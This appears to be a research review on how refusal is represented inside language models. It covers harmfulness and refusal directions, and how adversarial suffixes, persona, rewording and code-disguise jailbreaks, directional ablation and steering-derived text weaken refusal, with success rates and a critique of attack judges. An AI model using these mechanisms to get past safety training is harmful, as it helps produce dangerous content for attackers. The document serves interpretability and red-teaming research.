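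The choice of direction did affect the style of the refusals. The direction built from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, while the one for incomplete questions led to terse expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two components of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers amplified one, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When they amplified the other, it replied that a language model can't personally learn anything. But amplifying either component made the model refuse only about 15% of harmless questions, and only one had a clear effect when removed.

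To find out what the 11 directions had in common, the February study used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. In Gemma and Llama, a core set of refusal features recurred across the categories, while a longer list of features was tied to particular subjects or styles. Each direction appears to be a different mixture of these features.

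Some of the variation between the 11 directions may come from the topics of the requests. Son and colleagues, who used matched topics, found overlaps between safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals that were higher than most of those in the February study.

The shared core could result from how models learn to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that, in a small OLMo 2 model, training on the first few tokens of refusals pushes activations along the refusal direction. If most refusals in the training data open with the same words, most of these pushes point the same way. More varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions, but the researchers doubt that variety alone would be a complete defence.

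### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

This leaves open whether a refusal direction represents harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, where the chat template ends.

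Activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of the request, but by whether the model was about to answer or refuse at the end of the template. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for answered requests at the second.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two overlapped by only about 0.1. But adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so the usual addition test doesn't distinguish them.

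They therefore had the models judge whether a request could cause harm instead of carrying it out, answering "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request about making a cake, the models answered "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, pushing against the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

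The harmfulness direction clearly influenced the models' judgements. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and the sort of word a refusal direction promotes. In the comments on the LessWrong post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the direction is named for what it does, and that it may work fairly shallowly, by eliciting words with a refusing sense. If so, it might produce "No" whatever the model had concluded about the request, and the unchanged answer would be weak evidence that the judgement hadn't changed.

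Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that pushing along a harm direction reversed 33% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random pushes of the same size.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the link between refusal and moral judgement varies between models. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its accuracy on moral judgements only from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. So Llama's refusal direction seems to carry something that the model also uses to judge right and wrong.

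A more detailed experiment supports the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts and copied activations from one to the other, first in full and then only the part that represents moral content. In OLMo-3, copying the moral part alone reproduced 66% of the effect that full copying had on judgement, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore appear to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while Llama's appear to depend on moral content more broadly. However, the OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs, and the difference between 66% and 24% was not statistically significant.

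Low overlap alone is poor evidence that two directions represent different things. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) describes an earlier analysis that found an overlap of about 0.1 between a direction for harmful content and one for refusal. Kwon at first concluded that refusal relied on a separate feature from harm, then retracted this. The low figure came largely from the model refusing harmless requests that contained alarming words. When Kwon varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all the harmful requests, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of those that didn't.

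These results are compatible with the distinction Zhao and colleagues draw between harm and refusal signals. A model can base its decision to refuse mainly on a harm signal and still represent that decision in a different signal.

### Reading the decision itself

In July 2026, Kwon also looked for a direction that separates refusing from complying when every request is harmful. Kwon started each reply with a few noncommittal words, and Qwen2.5 1.5B then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Kwon rated each candidate direction by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

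| What Kwon used to read the decision | AUC |
|---|---|
| Harm direction | 0.640 |
| Difference in means between refused and answered requests | 0.648 |
| Best single direction across all layers and early reply positions | 0.727 |
| Linear probe on the full activation | about 0.85 |

Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many directions, with no single refusal direction. The AUC figures don't establish this, because a linear probe also scores each activation along a single direction, defined by its weights. They do show that a simple average difference can miss much of the readable signal, as in the earlier formality example, where the probe cancelled out unrelated variation. A better sign that the decision is spread out is that the three main axes of variation gave an AUC of only 0.74, which kept rising as Kwon added more axes. Kwon treats this result as exploratory because a sample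 of only 70 requests makes estimates that use many dimensions look better than they are.

The probe outperformed the best single direction by 0.06 to 0.12 in Qwen models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In SmolLM2 1.7B, one direction predicted the decision as well as the full probe did. That model also refused the least, turning down only 63% of harmful requests in normal use. Kwon suggests that weakly enforced refusal may not need a distributed representation, but has not tested this.

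Kwon used a more committal opening to make the model comply, then added the difference-in-means direction to try to bring refusal back. This restored no refusals at any strength, perhaps partly because the direction captured the model's decision poorly. The test is also harder than making a model refuse an ordinary harmless request, because the reply had already begun with a promise to help. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the original addition experiments.

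### The same direction in different architectures

All the experiments so far used models that move information between tokens with attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, September 2026) included Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. It has no attention and instead carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token.

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through different models and fitted a rotation that lined up the models' activations as closely as possible. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't stretch or reshape one model's activations to make them fit, as a more flexible map could. They used the rotation to transfer a harm probe from one model to another. On a held-out type of request, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the target model's own probe. When they fitted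 the rotation to activations from mismatched prompts, the AUC dropped to 0.33.

Refusal directions also transferred between transformers and state-space models. Across six transfers, removing the mapped direction increased harmful answers about as much as removing the target model's own direction, while removing mapped random directions had a far smaller effect. The results were weaker in RWKV-6, which uses another kind of recurrence, and in the attention part of Zamba2, a hybrid of a transformer and a state-space model.

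The refusal direction is therefore unlikely to be specific to attention. It is less certain how much else the models share, because the rotation was fitted on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. It could have matched the average difference between those two groups even if the models otherwise represented refusal quite differently. Bosco and Srinivasan also mapped only one average direction from each model, so their results don't rule out several refusal directions in each model.

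### What would decide between the explanations

The 11 category directions could reflect distinct mechanisms or be rough estimates of a common one. Researchers could test this by subtracting the shared component from each direction and measuring the effect of what is left. If the remainder of the hate-speech direction still controlled refusals of hate speech but not of other requests, the model would have a mechanism specific to that category. If it changed only the wording of refusals, the shared component would mostly determine whether the model refuses.

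A small change to Zhao and colleagues' experiment would also test whether a direction represents harm. Researchers could ask the model whether a harmless request could cause harm and whether it is safe, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. The normal answers are "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the second. A direction that made the model treat the request as harmful would reverse both answers, while one that only promoted refusing words would produce "No" both times.

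## What adversarial text does to the refusal signal

Someone who can only send text to a model can't edit its activations directly, but the wording of the text affects how far they point along the refusal direction. Input attacks rely on this. People write some of these attacks by hand, for example by putting a harmful request inside a role-play scenario. Others add an adversarial suffix, which is text found by automated search that usually looks like gibberish.

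### Searching for a reply or for an internal state

The best-known automated search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It looks for a suffix that makes the reply likely to start with a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here's how to". Since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a model that begins by agreeing often goes on to answer. Some newer searches instead look for text that leaves the refusal signal in the model's activations low just before the reply, without specifying any words for the reply. Both kinds of search require white-box access because they use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the target, but the finished text can be used without that access.

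A search can find text that makes the model start by offering help, or text that lowers its refusal signal, and still fail to produce a harmful answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) records failed attacks in which the model offered to help and then refused. A model with a low refusal signal may also answer without refusing but write nothing harmful, as the altered Llama did when it explained that the Earth is round.

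GCG doesn't target the refusal signal, so if the signal falls when a GCG suffix works, that is some evidence that refusal depends on the signal.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested how a single adversarial suffix affects the refusal signal in a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. They gave the model each of 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes control for the effect of adding any text.

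At the last token before the reply, the model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction when harmful instructions had no suffix or a random one. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level seen for harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal in the model's attention heads, which work in parallel and each weight earlier tokens differently. They identified the heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. On an ordinary harmful instruction, these heads attended mainly to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mainly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction shrank.

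This fits well with the causal test, in which removing the direction by hand also stops refusals. But the result comes from one suffix in one small model, and the measurements can't show whether the shift in attention caused the attack to succeed.

### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the causal link on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions.

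To find out how the suffix affected the reply, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. The attacks consistently failed when this was done to the chat template tokens just before the reply, but only occasionally when it was done to other parts. To test whether the suffix was only supplying the first agreeable word, the researchers started the reply with an agreeable phrase and again blocked the template tokens' attention to the suffix. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

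They also ran the test in the opposite direction on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same harmful instruction, but only one had succeeded as an attack. Copying what attention delivered to the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. So the effect of these suffixes depends largely on a few tokens just before the reply, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

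Ben-Tov and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to what attention adds at the last template token. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other text in the same position, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and handwritten demands to cooperate. They call this dominance hijacking. In some layers, nearly everything that attention added came from the suffix, and the harmful instruction contributed almost nothing.

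Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to work on more instructions. Each suffix came from a search on a single instruction, but most worked on at least a few others, and those that worked on the most were consistently among the strongest hijackers. This is a correlation, and the detailed analysis covers one attack method in a model with 2 billion parameters, with the main checks repeated in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. Hijacking is still a plausible reason for the drop in the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues measured, because if little information from the harmful words reaches the last token, there is little to produce the signal there.

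### Harm signals that survive

*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that seems to conflict with this. The researchers used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna 13B. The direction classified more than 90% of new instructions correctly, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a GCG suffix, even though the model refused only 16% of harmful requests with such a suffix in a related test. They concluded that the model complied for some reason other than perceiving the requests as harmless.

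The 90% figure is the experiment's accuracy at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) instead describes it as the share of successful jailbreaks in which the model represents the request as harmful. Accuracy can stay high while the signal weakens. For example, if a suffix lowers the reading for harmful requests from 10 to 4 and harmless requests stay near 1, a threshold of 2.5 still sorts the two groups perfectly, although a reading of 4 may be too low to trigger a refusal.

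This can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal signal in the small Qwen model fell to its level on harmless requests. The two experiments may also have measured different signals, one for harmfulness and the other for refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two and found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. In Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal still flagged 75% of the prompts that had used persuasion to get past refusal.

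The architecture also guarantees that some of the harmfulness signal survives a suffix. Attention only passes information forwards, so text added after a request can't change the activations at the request's own tokens, including any sign of harm the model has computed there. The suffix can only affect whether later positions pick up that signal, which is where Ben-Tov and colleagues found the disruption. The guarantee doesn't apply to a role-play scenario placed before the request, or to a request that an attacker has reworded.

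### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that they don't

Part of the refusal signal can survive an attack, so the distinction between harmfulness and refusal doesn't explain everything. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the refusal direction to individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts from several methods, including GCG and automated rewriting, and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the attacked version. This left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

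About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly early in the network, responded to harmful requests but much less to the attacked versions. A similar number, mostly later in the network, responded even more strongly to the attacked versions. The harmful words had much the same effect on both groups. The difference came from the wording the attack added, which lowered the first group's responses by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second group's by about as much.

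Yin and colleagues tested whether the early heads mattered by suppressing them on harmful requests that contained no attack text. The attack success rate rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. Suppressing the same number of random heads gave rates of 4% and 10%. Suppressing the early heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real attack works this way.

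It is less clear how much of the refusal signal survives. During successful attacks, the average size of the contributions from heads in the middle of the network was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. But this average ignores whether a head pushes towards refusal or away from it. For example, contributions of 3, 2 and −5 have an average size of 3.3 but add up to zero. Many heads could therefore stay active while the total signal at the last token collapses, which would make these figures compatible with what Arditi and colleagues saw.

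There is better evidence that information about harm survives in some form. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads internal activations without further training. On one set of adversarial prompts, the detector for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the model's own refusals scored 0.48. For Llama 2, the two scores on the same prompts were nearly equal, at 0.88 for the detector and 0.89 for refusals.

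### Different attacks, different signals

If attacks lower different signals, pooling them could produce confusing averages. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a July 2026 study, therefore compared three kinds of handwritten or automated jailbreak, using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report the following pattern among successful attacks:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
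|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | High | High |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns. The persona attack fits the earlier idea that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. With the code disguise, the activations before the reply looked much like those for harmless requests, so that attack doesn't fit the idea.

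Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply, but with rewriting the refusal signal was high and the model still complied. Their direction may have captured something that accompanies refusal without causing it. The measurements also come from a late part of the network, where the two directions are furthest apart, whereas in the middle of the network they nearly coincide. The signal may therefore not have been high in the layers that determined the answer. However, Chua and colleagues report that the pattern holds across the range of layers where the two directions are separate.

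The low harmfulness signal for rewritten requests may also be partly accurate. Rewriting changes the meaning of the text as well as its style, so some rewritten requests may be less harmful on their face.

The table's last column is the basis for a stronger claim, that the model recognises harmful content as it writes, but too late to change course. This would fit the finding that safety training acts mostly on the opening tokens. But the harmfulness direction for replies came from comparing harmful replies with replies to ordinary harmless prompts, so it may partly reflect subject matter. Chua and colleagues also measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. The signal clearly changes once the reply begins, but it is less clear that the model is recognising harm.

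Chua and colleagues left out gradient-based attacks, including adversarial suffixes, because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. However, that earlier analysis covered only one suffix and did not measure harmfulness separately.

Separating the two signals therefore resolves part of the conflict by explaining how a model can refuse far less often while a probe still detects harm. This explanation fits persona attacks well and suffixes reasonably well. It doesn't support the claim in Zhao and colleagues' abstract that a model's internal understanding of harmfulness is more robust than its decision to refuse, at least not for every attack, because rewriting and code disguises lowered the harmfulness signal too. A direct test would measure both signals at the same positions, in the same models, for suffixes as well as the other attacks.

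### Explaining one attack at a time

Kumar and Ahuja doubt that any single explanation covers all jailbreaks, because different attacks may work through different concepts, and the same attack may work differently on requests about violence than on requests about hacking. In work from May 2026, they looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a particular successful attack fail.

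The experiment used two prompts, a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. A sparse autoencoder broke the activations for both into interpretable features. Each step then copied the value of one feature at one token from the refused prompt into the jailbreak prompt, using the change likely to bring the model's first output token closest to a refusal. The process ended when the model refused or after 20 changes.

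In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to restore refusal, even quite early in the network. In Gemma 3 27B, it took about nine, and they had to come later in the network. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed to restore refusal within 20 changes. Steering along the refusal direction can also restore refusal, but it typically alters every token of the prompt, so it gives little idea of which parts matter.

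In Llama's early layers, the most effective changes were mainly at the words and punctuation of the user's request. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards the template tokens, though some punctuation in the request still mattered. This agrees with the other evidence that information about the request collects near the end of the prompt.

In one example, a role-play prompt told Llama it was running in a special developer mode and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in the middle of the network restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at a template token. The other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. So the attack seems to have worked partly by weakening a sign of harm and partly by making the prompt resemble an ordinary request for programming help. A plot of only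 harmfulness and refusal would not show the second effect.

Earlier in the network, it took five changes to restore the refusal under the same attack, and the explanation made less sense. The fifth change brought the refusal back even though it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature.

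The copied values come from the same request without the jailbreak, so each change undoes a real difference between the two prompts. This makes the explanations more convincing than ones based on arbitrary changes, though a different set of changes might restore refusal just as well. The main measure of success was only whether the first output token matched that of the original refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja note cases where this was misleading.

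### Reproducing an activation change with text

All these experiments start with text that works and measure its effect inside the model. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, an ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis from August, Akar (2026) instead chose a change to the activations first and then searched for text that would have the same effect.

Akar made these changes by adding directions, known as steering vectors. One vector made models reply in German, and another pushed them away from refusing. For each, Akar recorded the activations just before the reply with the vector added, and searched for a suffix that would produce similar activations without it. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

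| Outcome | With the vector | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in German | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Reply without a stock refusal phrase | 18 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Reply that a classifier judged harmful | 11 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

The text did almost as well as the vector at producing German, and in three other small models it succeeded on 97 to 100% of requests. It was also good at removing refusal phrases, but it produced only about half as many harmful answers as the vector, which succeeded on only half the requests. The samples were small, and most runs used a single random seed. Results also depend on the choice of judge. Akar found that re-judging an earlier activation-based method gave much lower success rates than those published.

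For German, Akar also derived a vector from the text by averaging the activation changes that the successful and unsuccessful suffixes caused. Adding this vector to the model's activations, with no suffix in the prompt, produced German replies to 80% of requests. This supports the idea that the text and the original vector affect the model in similar ways, at least for language. Akar did not report the same test for refusal.

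When Akar searched for one text that would work on many requests, the match to the target activations was about as close for refusal as for German, so a poorer match doesn't seem to explain why refusal was harder. Akar suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with giving harmful answers. If so, text could copy the vector's effect fairly closely and still mostly produce replies that neither refuse nor cause harm.

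## Published success rates and what they measure

Published success rates for refusal-direction attacks depend on what each study counted as a success, so they mean little without that definition. For example, Akar's text attack on Gemma 2 2B has a success rate of 91% if every reply without a stock refusal counts, but 27% if the reply has to be harmful.

### From replies to a success rate

The calculation itself is simple:

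attack success rate = requests on which the attack succeeded ÷ requests tested

The judge is the method used to decide which attacks succeeded. The judge that takes the least compute is phrase matching, which searches a reply for stock refusals such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none.

Safety classifiers are models trained to label text. Llama Guard, from Meta, labels replies as safe or unsafe. The classifier released with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models, checks whether a reply carries out the specific behaviour requested.

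A model judge is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions. The judge from StrongREJECT, another test set, scores any refusal as zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Reading every reply by hand is slow, so researchers usually label a sample and use it to check an automated judge.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to every attack prompt and calculated both the average score and the highest. An attack with a 10% chance of working on each independent try has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, report success rates for GCG on Gemma 2 2B of 20% with one attempt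 and 53% with ten, and use the 53% figure in their main comparison with other attacks.

### How well judges agree with people

Phrase matching did badly when *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared it with human labels. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) used the same replies to compare six judges that are more elaborate than phrase matching. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) checked a recent model judge against two people.

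| Study | Phrase matching | Safety classifiers | Model judges | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 200 replies | 56% | Llama Guard 72%, HarmBench 78%, Llama Guard 2 88% | – | about 95% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 62% | – | GPT-4 92% | 93% |
| Mu, 400 replies | – | HarmBench 88% | StrongREJECT 90%, JADES 92% | – |
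| *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, 288 replies | – | – | GPT-5-mini 81–82% | 76% |

The rows use different replies and different definitions of success, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Mu counted partly successful attacks as successes. JADES breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the answers separately. It did best on both of Mu's datasets, but its developers also built the dataset in the table.

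The last row is also a reason to treat the human labels with caution. If two people disagree on almost a quarter of replies, the line between harmful and harmless is unclear, and 82% agreement with one person may be about as good as a judge can do.

The kinds of error a judge makes matter more than its overall agreement. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, phrase matching and GPT-4 both missed 13.2% of the successful attacks. But phrase matching also counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. The effect on a measured success rate follows from

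measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of successes missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of failures miscounted

For an attack that really works on 10% of requests, phrase matching would give 0.10 × 0.868 + 0.90 × 0.532, or about 57%. Other true rates give:

| True success rate | Rate by phrase matching | Rate by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 5% |
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 83% | 79% |

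Phrase matching therefore overstates success most when an attack mostly fails, and the two judges nearly agree when the attack mostly works. These error rates won't carry over exactly to other models or attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), for instance, found that a GPT judge agreed especially poorly with people on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3, while Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

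A judge can also get the overall rate about right while misjudging many individual replies. Mu's second dataset contains 330 replies without explicit refusals, 73 of which people had labelled successful attacks. One model judge, from JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate, but people had labelled only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes as successful. Calculating from Mu's figures gives about 55 real successes that the judge found, 18 that it missed and 30 replies that it wrongly counted as successes. Because the missed successes offset most of the false ones, the judge's success rate would be 26%, close to the 22% from human labels. However, about a third of the 85 replies it counted as successes would be unreliable examples of how the attack works.

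Some evidence is more favourable to phrase matching. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) scored judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that are real successes with the share of real successes that are flagged. On human-labelled HarmBench replies, a rule that looks for refusals at the start of a reply scored 0.74, while the study's proposed method scored between 0.54 and 0.79. But 45% of those replies were real successes, so a judge that flagged every reply would have scored 0.62.

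*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) also found that, in models edited to stop refusing, phrase matching did not undercount refusals on average relative to WildGuard, an automated refusal classifier. For individual models, the two counts differed by an average of 7 percentage points. This result is compatible with the poor agreement in the table because both of Young's methods counted refusals, and phrase matching can measure those fairly well even if it is a poor measure of how often a model gives a harmful answer.

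### One attack under three judges

In July 2026, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, scored the same replies from Llama 2 7B with three judges. They tested ordinary GCG, five versions of a suffix search aimed at the refusal signal, and directional ablation:

| | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
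| GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffixes aimed at the refusal signal | 76–91% | 0–9% | 0–4% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The suffix that scored 91% by phrase matching scored 1% on HarmBench.

Phrase matching gave a success rate of 39% even with no attack (first row), which explains part of the gap. Neither of the other judges found any harmful replies in that row, so Llama 2 was probably refusing in words that weren't on the list.

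The rise from 39% to 91% shows that the suffix changed how the model replied, but HarmBench's classifier counted almost none of the new replies as harmful answers. An overly strict classifier or an inability of Llama 2 to answer such requests probably doesn't fully explain this. As the ablation row shows, the same classifier counted 62% of Llama 2's replies as harmful once the refusal direction was removed.

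Cakar and colleagues conclude that targeting the refusal signal worked at least as well as GCG. Its success rate was up to 15 percentage points higher when measured by phrase matching, but at most 4 points higher on HarmBench, where the five versions also ranked differently. The researchers acknowledge that phrase matching can produce both false positives and false negatives, and suggest using more robust judges in future work.

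Suffixes can work on Llama 2 despite the near-zero rates, which Cakar and colleagues got from a short search with one suffix for every request. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured a 34% success rate on a Llama 2 model with a separate GCG suffix for each of 50 requests, using Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The rate was 88% when they used whichever of the 50 suffixes did best across all the requests. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose and scored the suffix on the same requests, but it shows how much a rate depends on the search and selection as well as the model.

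### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Cakar and colleagues don't describe the replies their figures are based on, but Winninger and colleagues give examples from their own attacks of what can go wrong.

Some replies begin by agreeing and then refuse. Gemma 2 2B began one reply with "Sure, here's a tutorial" on hacking a government database, then declined in the next sentence to give information on illegal activities. A judge that checked only the first few words would have counted this reply as a successful attack.

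Other replies change the subject, and these need not contain a refusal phrase. When asked about making a bomb, Llama nearly always gave cake recipes with an "explosion" of flavours. Other attacks led models to write Python code with a class named "Bomb". Winninger and colleagues partly attribute this to their example requests, which included a lot about hacking and little about explosives. They also found that attack text about as long as the request could change the request's meaning, so the model answered a different question.

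A reply can also look harmful but contain nothing useful. When asked how to hack a bank, Llama 3.2 1B wrote a short program that printed messages such as "Transferring funds..." and had placeholders where the hacking code would be. A safety classifier labelled it harmful. The same kind of classifier labelled another reply harmless, although it outlined how a terrorist group might infiltrate a government agency. Both mistakes seem to have occurred because the labels depended more on the tone of the text than on what a reader could do with it.

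A high success rate can also come from a model that produces gibberish. Cakar and colleagues report 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters), but mark the figure with an asterisk because the attack had made the model incoherent.

Even a coherent and relevant answer may be wrong. This is hard to check for dangerous requests, since few researchers can or should verify the answers. Young describes a way around this, which is to train models to refuse harmless topics, jailbreak them, and grade their answers. In that work, jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. The drop presumably varied a lot between attacks, but a judge who can't assess correctness will still tend to overstate what an attacker gains.

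### The 80 to 91% results, and a second opinion

In March 2025, Winninger and colleagues reported the highest success rates for an attack of this kind on the model it was made for. They used a linear probe for harmfulness to guide the search for attack text. Success rates were 80 to 91% on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Without an attack, three of the models answered none of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 12%.

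Winninger and colleagues filtered out explicit refusals, then had a model judge score the remaining replies and checked the ambiguous ones by hand, so these figures are not based on phrase matching.

Akar later re-judged outputs from this work with the HarmBench classifier, found substantially lower success rates, and attributed the difference to the choice of judge. Akar's thesis gives no figures for the re-judging, so readers can't tell how far the 80 to 91% should come down.

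The thesis reports results from rerunning a different version of the attack, guided by the refusal direction instead of a probe. On Gemma 2 2B, all 22 replies avoided refusal phrases, but HarmBench classified only one (4.5%) as harmful. A second run, changed to be closer to Akar's method, reached 22.7%. Winninger and colleagues had reported 54% for the direction-guided version on the same model.

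One success in 22 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23%, but not with 54%. The judge may not be the only reason for the difference. Akar's requests came from 22 different categories, while Winninger and colleagues drew theirs from AdvBench, an older set. By their count, 46% of AdvBench requests concern cybersecurity, and many are near-duplicates. An attack that works on hacking requests would look stronger on that set.

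It's also not clear that the lower figures are correct. The HarmBench classifier makes many errors, and the original judging included some human checks. Akar also considered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, but their safety filters made it hard to get scores from them. Human labels on the original outputs, made without seeing the judges' verdicts, would settle the question.

These are the main results for attacks on the model they were made for. All come from small, open-weight models:

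| Study and date | Model | Requests | Phrase matching | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winninger and colleagues, March 2025, probe-guided | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Selection from AdvBench | – | 91% (model judge and manual checks) |
| Same | Llama 3.2 1B | Same | – | 88% (same) |
| Same | Gemma 2 2B | Same | – | 84% (same) |
| Same | Llama 3.2 3B | Same | – | 80% (same) |
| Cakar and colleagues, July 2026, aimed at the refusal signal | Llama 2 7B | Number not stated | 76–91% | 0–4% (HarmBench) |
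| Akar, August 2026, rerun of the direction-guided attack | Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 100% | 4.5% (HarmBench) |
| Akar, August 2026, own attack | Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 91% | 27% (HarmBench) |
| Same | Qwen3 1.7B | 22 | 91% | 41% (HarmBench) |

Wherever both kinds of judge scored the same replies, phrase matching gave a success rate at least twice as high. The table doesn't show that attacks aimed at the refusal signal generally beat older ones. In Akar's HarmBench tests on Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary GCG reached 50% and the activation-based attack reached 41%. On Gemma 2 2B, GCG reached 14% and the activation-based attack reached 27%. With 22 requests, each of these gaps amounts to two or three replies.

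### Does success fall as models get larger?

Cakar and colleagues also attacked four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, and counted successes by phrase matching:

| Gemma 3 model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 100% (incoherent replies) |
| 1 billion | 58% |
| 4 billion | 34% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The researchers did not test the 27-billion-parameter version because the attack had already failed completely on the 12-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions, and describe a possible "representational phase transition" as models grow.

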